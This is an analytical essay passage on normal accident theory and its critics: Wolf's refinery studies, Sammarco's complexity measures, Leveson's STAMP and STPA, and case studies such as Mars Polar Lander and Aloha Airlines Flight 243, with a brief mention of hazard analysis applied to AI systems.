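The claim that an accident will eventually happen is almost impossible to refute. It is easier to test whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than similar systems that are simpler and more loosely coupled.

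### Attempts to measure complexity and coupling

Frederick Wolf tested the theory on American oil refineries. His article *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that very few people had tested it since Perrow's book came out. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes the method from Wolf's 2000 doctoral thesis. Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes connect or where operators monitor and control the flow. He used these to calculate an index of complexity, which represented the maximum number of states the refinery could be in.

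Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions. In a further paper, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997. He used resource availability as a factor associated with coupling and found a statistically significant relationship with reliability (p = .01).

Wolf's study is better evidence than a comparison between industries. All the plants were refineries, so their hazards were similar, and Wolf rated each one separately, much as Leveson's group later recommended.

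But there are other possible explanations. A larger refinery tends to have more units and pipes, and so more places where something can leak, even if its failures never interact. Resources are also an ambiguous sign of coupling. Perrow would point out that a refinery with few spare people and parts has little slack, but Hopkins would point out that it may also neglect maintenance. And counting all releases and fires mixes system accidents with component failures. Wolf's results therefore suggest that complexity and coupling help to predict accidents in general, while Perrow's claim was about system accidents.

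Sammarco, an electrical engineer who worked on mine safety for the US government, tried to measure complexity in computer systems. Hopkins had criticised "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling", and Sammarco wanted to supply criteria that engineers could use before building a system. He drew a system's requirements as a network, with arrows showing which variables depended on which others. He then proposed 15 measures of the network, such as the number of independent paths through it, to cover three of Perrow's signs of complexity: interconnected parts, common-mode connections and multiple controls.

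Sammarco tested the measures on a simulated system that controlled office lights. Thirty-two volunteers used a simpler and a more complex version for three sets of tasks, and rated how predictable, observable and usable each version was. He discarded the answers of four people who had given almost everything top marks even though observers saw them struggle.

The volunteers rated the complex version as less predictable, with a median score of about 2.5 out of 5 on each set of tasks, compared with 4.4 or more for the simpler version. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings.

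The experiment shows that engineers can count some signs of complexity in a design, and that these signs are related to how confusing people find it. Sammarco cautions that he tested one system on a fairly uniform group, mostly people in technical jobs, and that his measures can't predict what will happen in other systems. The study also didn't measure tight coupling as Perrow defined it, and it measured confusion rather than accidents.

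Measuring complexity from a design can also miss the connections that nobody intended, which especially worried Perrow. Sammarco's network contains only the connections written into the requirements. A diagram of how the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was supposed to work would not have shown the route oil took to its engine room.

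## Are these accidents inevitable, or can they be designed out?

Leveson's group denies that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, because engineers who can find some of the complexity in a design may also be able to remove it. Dulac and colleagues call Perrow's conclusion "overly pessimistic" and say he reached it because he considered only one engineering solution, redundancy.

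### Redundancy and its alternatives

Redundancy works well against independent failures. If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand starts, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in a million. But a shared cause can make every copy fail at once. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs without their O-rings, the rubber rings that seal them.

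O-rings also sealed the joints of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, with a second ring behind the first. In the 1986 disaster, the first ring's failure caused the second to fail. Leveson and colleagues add that managers launched in cold weather partly because the spare ring had made them overconfident that the shuttle would survive if the first ring failed.

Extra safety devices can also cause accidents directly. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson gives a software example in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in case one had errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, which was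 much more complex than the control software itself.

Perrow made the same argument about redundancy, and the group finds it compelling. But the group disagrees with the conclusion he draws from it, because engineers have other ways to make a system safer, many of them cheaper and more effective than redundancy. They can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire. They can also install an interlock, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door to high-voltage equipment.

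Some of these measures clearly reduce complexity. A plant that no longer has a poison on site doesn't need alarms and valves to contain it. But interlocks and monitors are still extra parts that can fail. The zirconium at Fermi wasn't a backup for another part, so the lesson from it applies to added safety devices in general. The group claims only that many of the alternatives avoid extra complexity, which is reasonable.

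It is wrong about Perrow, however. He recommended redesigning dangerous systems to make them more linear and loosely coupled, and gave examples of designs that had become safer this way. Dulac and colleagues write that his two factors provide "a clue" to safer design, but Perrow had already used them for that purpose.

The remaining disagreement is about how far redesign can go. Perrow thought some processes require complexity. Leveson and colleagues reply that he confused natural processes with the machines people build around them. A nuclear reaction may have many features of tight coupling, but engineers can design very different reactors to control it. Perrow's own comparison of steam generators supports Leveson and colleagues' argument.

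The group is less consistent about the drawbacks of simpler, decoupled designs. Dulac and colleagues say these designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while the 2009 paper says they are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Neither paper works through a redesign of nuclear power or nuclear weapons, which Perrow wanted to abandon.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

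Leveson also thinks that Perrow, like the high reliability researchers, focused too much on failures. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A valve can be reliable on its own, but nobody can judge whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

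Leveson's 2004 paper illustrates this with a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did as programmed. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only started to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve released the reactor's contents into the air.

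More reliable parts would not have prevented this, because every part worked as specified. Similarly, Dulac and colleagues point out that the operators at Three Mile Island were following their training when they made the accident worse.

Safety and reliability can conflict. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if only its most experienced pilots landed, and only in perfect weather, but then it couldn't train the others for combat. Leveson and colleagues remark that the surest way to keep a chemical plant from harming anyone is not to build it, but an unbuilt plant produces nothing.

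Leveson calls the reactor accident a "system accident", but she uses the term more broadly than Perrow did. He applied it to accidents in which several failures interact, while she also includes accidents in which nothing fails. The two definitions differ less in practice than they seem to, because Perrow counted mistakes in design and procedures as failures and could have counted the instruction to leave the controls alone as one.

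### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

The group's main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the ground so that the software could switch off the engines. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software would have shut down the engines as soon as it began using the sensor data, at an altitude of 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

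The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so this explanation is an inference. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, couldn't rule out other causes but expressed little doubt about this one.

An analyst using STAMP, Leveson's accident model, starts with a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always satisfy. For the lander, the engines had to stay on until it reached the surface. The analyst then looks for the controller that was supposed to enforce the constraint, which here was the landing software.

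Any controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process it controls. The software's model included whether the lander had touched down, and the software updated it using feedback from the leg sensors. The false signal made the model wrong, so the software issued a command that would have been correct on the ground, shutting down the engines while the lander was still in the air.

The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with the valve light and the filling tank. In both accidents, misleading feedback led to an action that would have been right in other circumstances.

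STAMP also treats engineers, managers and regulators as controllers, so the analysis also covers the people who built the lander. They knew about the false signals. Dr. Dobb's explains that the software was supposed to ignore them, but the written requirement didn't describe them specifically and the designers didn't account for them properly. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that neither the software specification nor the test plans required a check that brief false signals would do no harm.

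The managers had poor feedback too. JPL had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, so it used a small team and relied heavily on its contractor, Lockheed Martin. According to JPL's report, the laboratory's line managers had essentially no involvement in the project or visibility into it.

Leveson's group says that the software performed correctly, as its requirements specified. JPL's report says that it "did not behave in the manner intended". Both can be true if the written requirements didn't fully express what the engineers wanted. But the engineers had meant the software to ignore these signals, so the lander is a less clear example of an accident in which nothing failed than the chemical reactor is.

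It is also a poor example of an unforeseen accident. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft that September, more than 50 senior experts at JPL reviewed how the landing might go wrong. Their fault tree, a traditional diagram that works backwards from a loss to its possible causes, included a premature touchdown signal. After Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing to them, they had no concerns. Their final report is dated two days before the landing.

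A test with a brief false signal would probably have exposed the error, so the accident seems to have been avoidable. But it also shows that after a hazard is found, someone must still check that the protection against it works, and that a reassuring description can mislead reviewers.

### Does STAMP prevent accidents?

A model that explains accidents well afterwards may not prevent them. As evidence that STAMP is practical, Leveson and colleagues cite several applications, including studies of the space shuttle programme, the US missile defence system and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital.

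The most specific result comes from a model of NASA's plan to return people to the Moon and go on to Mars. The model simulated how safety, budget, schedule and performance would affect one another, from Congress down to the engineers. Attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, mainly because people had to redo more work. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget, because engineers found fewer problems late in the project.

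If the model is right, managers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, which would weaken one of the pressures that Perrow blamed for accidents. But the result depends on the model's assumptions, and the paper doesn't compare accident rates before and after anyone used STAMP, so it can't show that the accidents Perrow called inevitable are avoidable.

The 2009 paper has better evidence of what careful control can achieve, although it comes from a programme that didn't use STAMP. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme aims to keep submarines from flooding and to ensure they can recover if they do. In 45 years, the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme through a failure of hull integrity, though submarines had other kinds of losses during the same period. Leveson and colleagues caution that SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose and that the Navy doesn't face commercial competition. Still, the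 record shows that an organisation can control one catastrophic hazard for decades, even in a complicated machine.

Other researchers have mostly evaluated STPA, a method that uses STAMP to look for hazards before accidents happen. Analysts examine the commands in a system and ask when giving one, or failing to give it, would be dangerous. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than Functional Hazard Analysis, another common method, for producing safety requirements for systems with a lot of software. This conclusion does not cover whether using STPA leads to fewer accidents.

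*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a trial at Google that comes closer to measuring prevention. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google estimated that an analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for so little work, but Google made the estimate in hindsight, and the study aimed to keep services running rather than prevent deaths.

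Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply Leveson's approach to artificial intelligence (AI). They call it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Bhopal came from inherently unforeseeable interactions. In their view, people knew about the hazards, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Yet they also cite Perrow for the idea that failure is a normal behaviour of a system, and they argue that safety work can reduce risk but never eliminate it. They conclude that an AI model's good test scores can't establish that the whole system around it is safe. They support this with evidence from past disasters rather than a trial of STAMP.

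### When well-founded beliefs are wrong

Hazard analysis depends on what engineers believe about their materials and machines. Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that some of these beliefs will be false even when engineers have good reasons to hold them. This may be the best argument that some accidents are inevitable, although it differs from Perrow's.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots landed the plane, and the only person who died was a flight attendant who had been swept out through the opening.

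Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a torn fuselage. Strips of metal divided the skin into small panels, so a crack would turn at the edge of a panel and open a flap, letting the air out safely. The design could tolerate cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers knew metal fatigue could cause tiny cracks around the rivets, but they believed no such crack could reach 40 inches between inspections.

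On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one. The metal strips couldn't stop a crack that long.

Boeing had tested its beliefs by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's working life, and had found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of metal and corroded them.

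A better test would have included these conditions. Downer replies that engineers can't test everything. A fully realistic test might need hundreds of aircraft and take decades, so engineers have to decide which conditions matter. They make that decision using the same theories they are trying to test.

Downer calls Flight 243 an "epistemic accident", one caused by a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. He doesn't consider it a normal accident, since a single major part failed from a known cause, fatigue. Innovation, not complexity or tight coupling, makes epistemic accidents more likely. Even a simple panel is risky if engineers have little experience with its material.

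Replacing a complicated system with a simpler but unfamiliar one could therefore reduce the risk of a normal accident but increase the risk of an epistemic one. Leveson makes a related point about nineteenth-century high-pressure steam engines, whose boilers exploded despite safety devices because engineers didn't yet understand what happened inside them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of Flight 243 called Aloha's maintenance programme deficient, while the airline said that the aircraft had met all the regulator's requirements. Hopkins could reasonably treat the accident as another management failure. Downer expects such disagreements and says that the flight is "illustrative more than evidential". He argues that if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, and some accidents come from false beliefs, then some accidents must be unavoidable.

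That is convincing as a claim about technology in general, but it doesn't show that any particular nuclear plant will have an accident, or that the accident will be catastrophic. Downer also emphasises that engineers learn from epistemic accidents. An accident that nobody could have avoided the first time may therefore be avoidable later. Engineers changed their approach to fatigue after Flight 243, and Downer wrote in 2010 that nothing like it had happened since.

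But learning this way requires surviving the first accident and finding its cause. In 1954, a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea, and investigators couldn't work out why. About three months later, another Comet was lost to the same cause. Investigators discovered only after the second accident that the square windows had concentrated stress at their corners.

### Lifeboats

Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers usually can't predict every way a complex system might fail. But they argue that engineers can still prevent whole classes of accidents by controlling a hazard, and can limit the harm from accidents they didn't foresee. For example, a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing everything that might sink it.

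This is a good argument that unforeseen accidents need not be disasters, but Perrow didn't think they had to be either. He thought that catastrophes needed additional bad luck. The argument leaves his claim that accidents are inevitable largely intact, because limiting the harm from an accident doesn't prevent the accident.

A safeguard against the unknown is most useful when it doesn't share the assumptions of the system it protects. On Flight 243, the metal strips in the fuselage were meant to limit the damage from a tear, but they failed because their design relied on the same false belief about cracks as the inspections did. The seat belts worked because they didn't depend on any theory of metal fatigue.

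The harm from an accident is easier to limit in some systems than in others. Passengers can wear seat belts, but it is much harder to protect a city from a nuclear weapon that explodes by accident. Dulac and colleagues don't think engineers can decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. They borrow a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who called such questions "trans-scientific" because they are partly moral and political. Perrow was answering one of these questions when he proposed abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.
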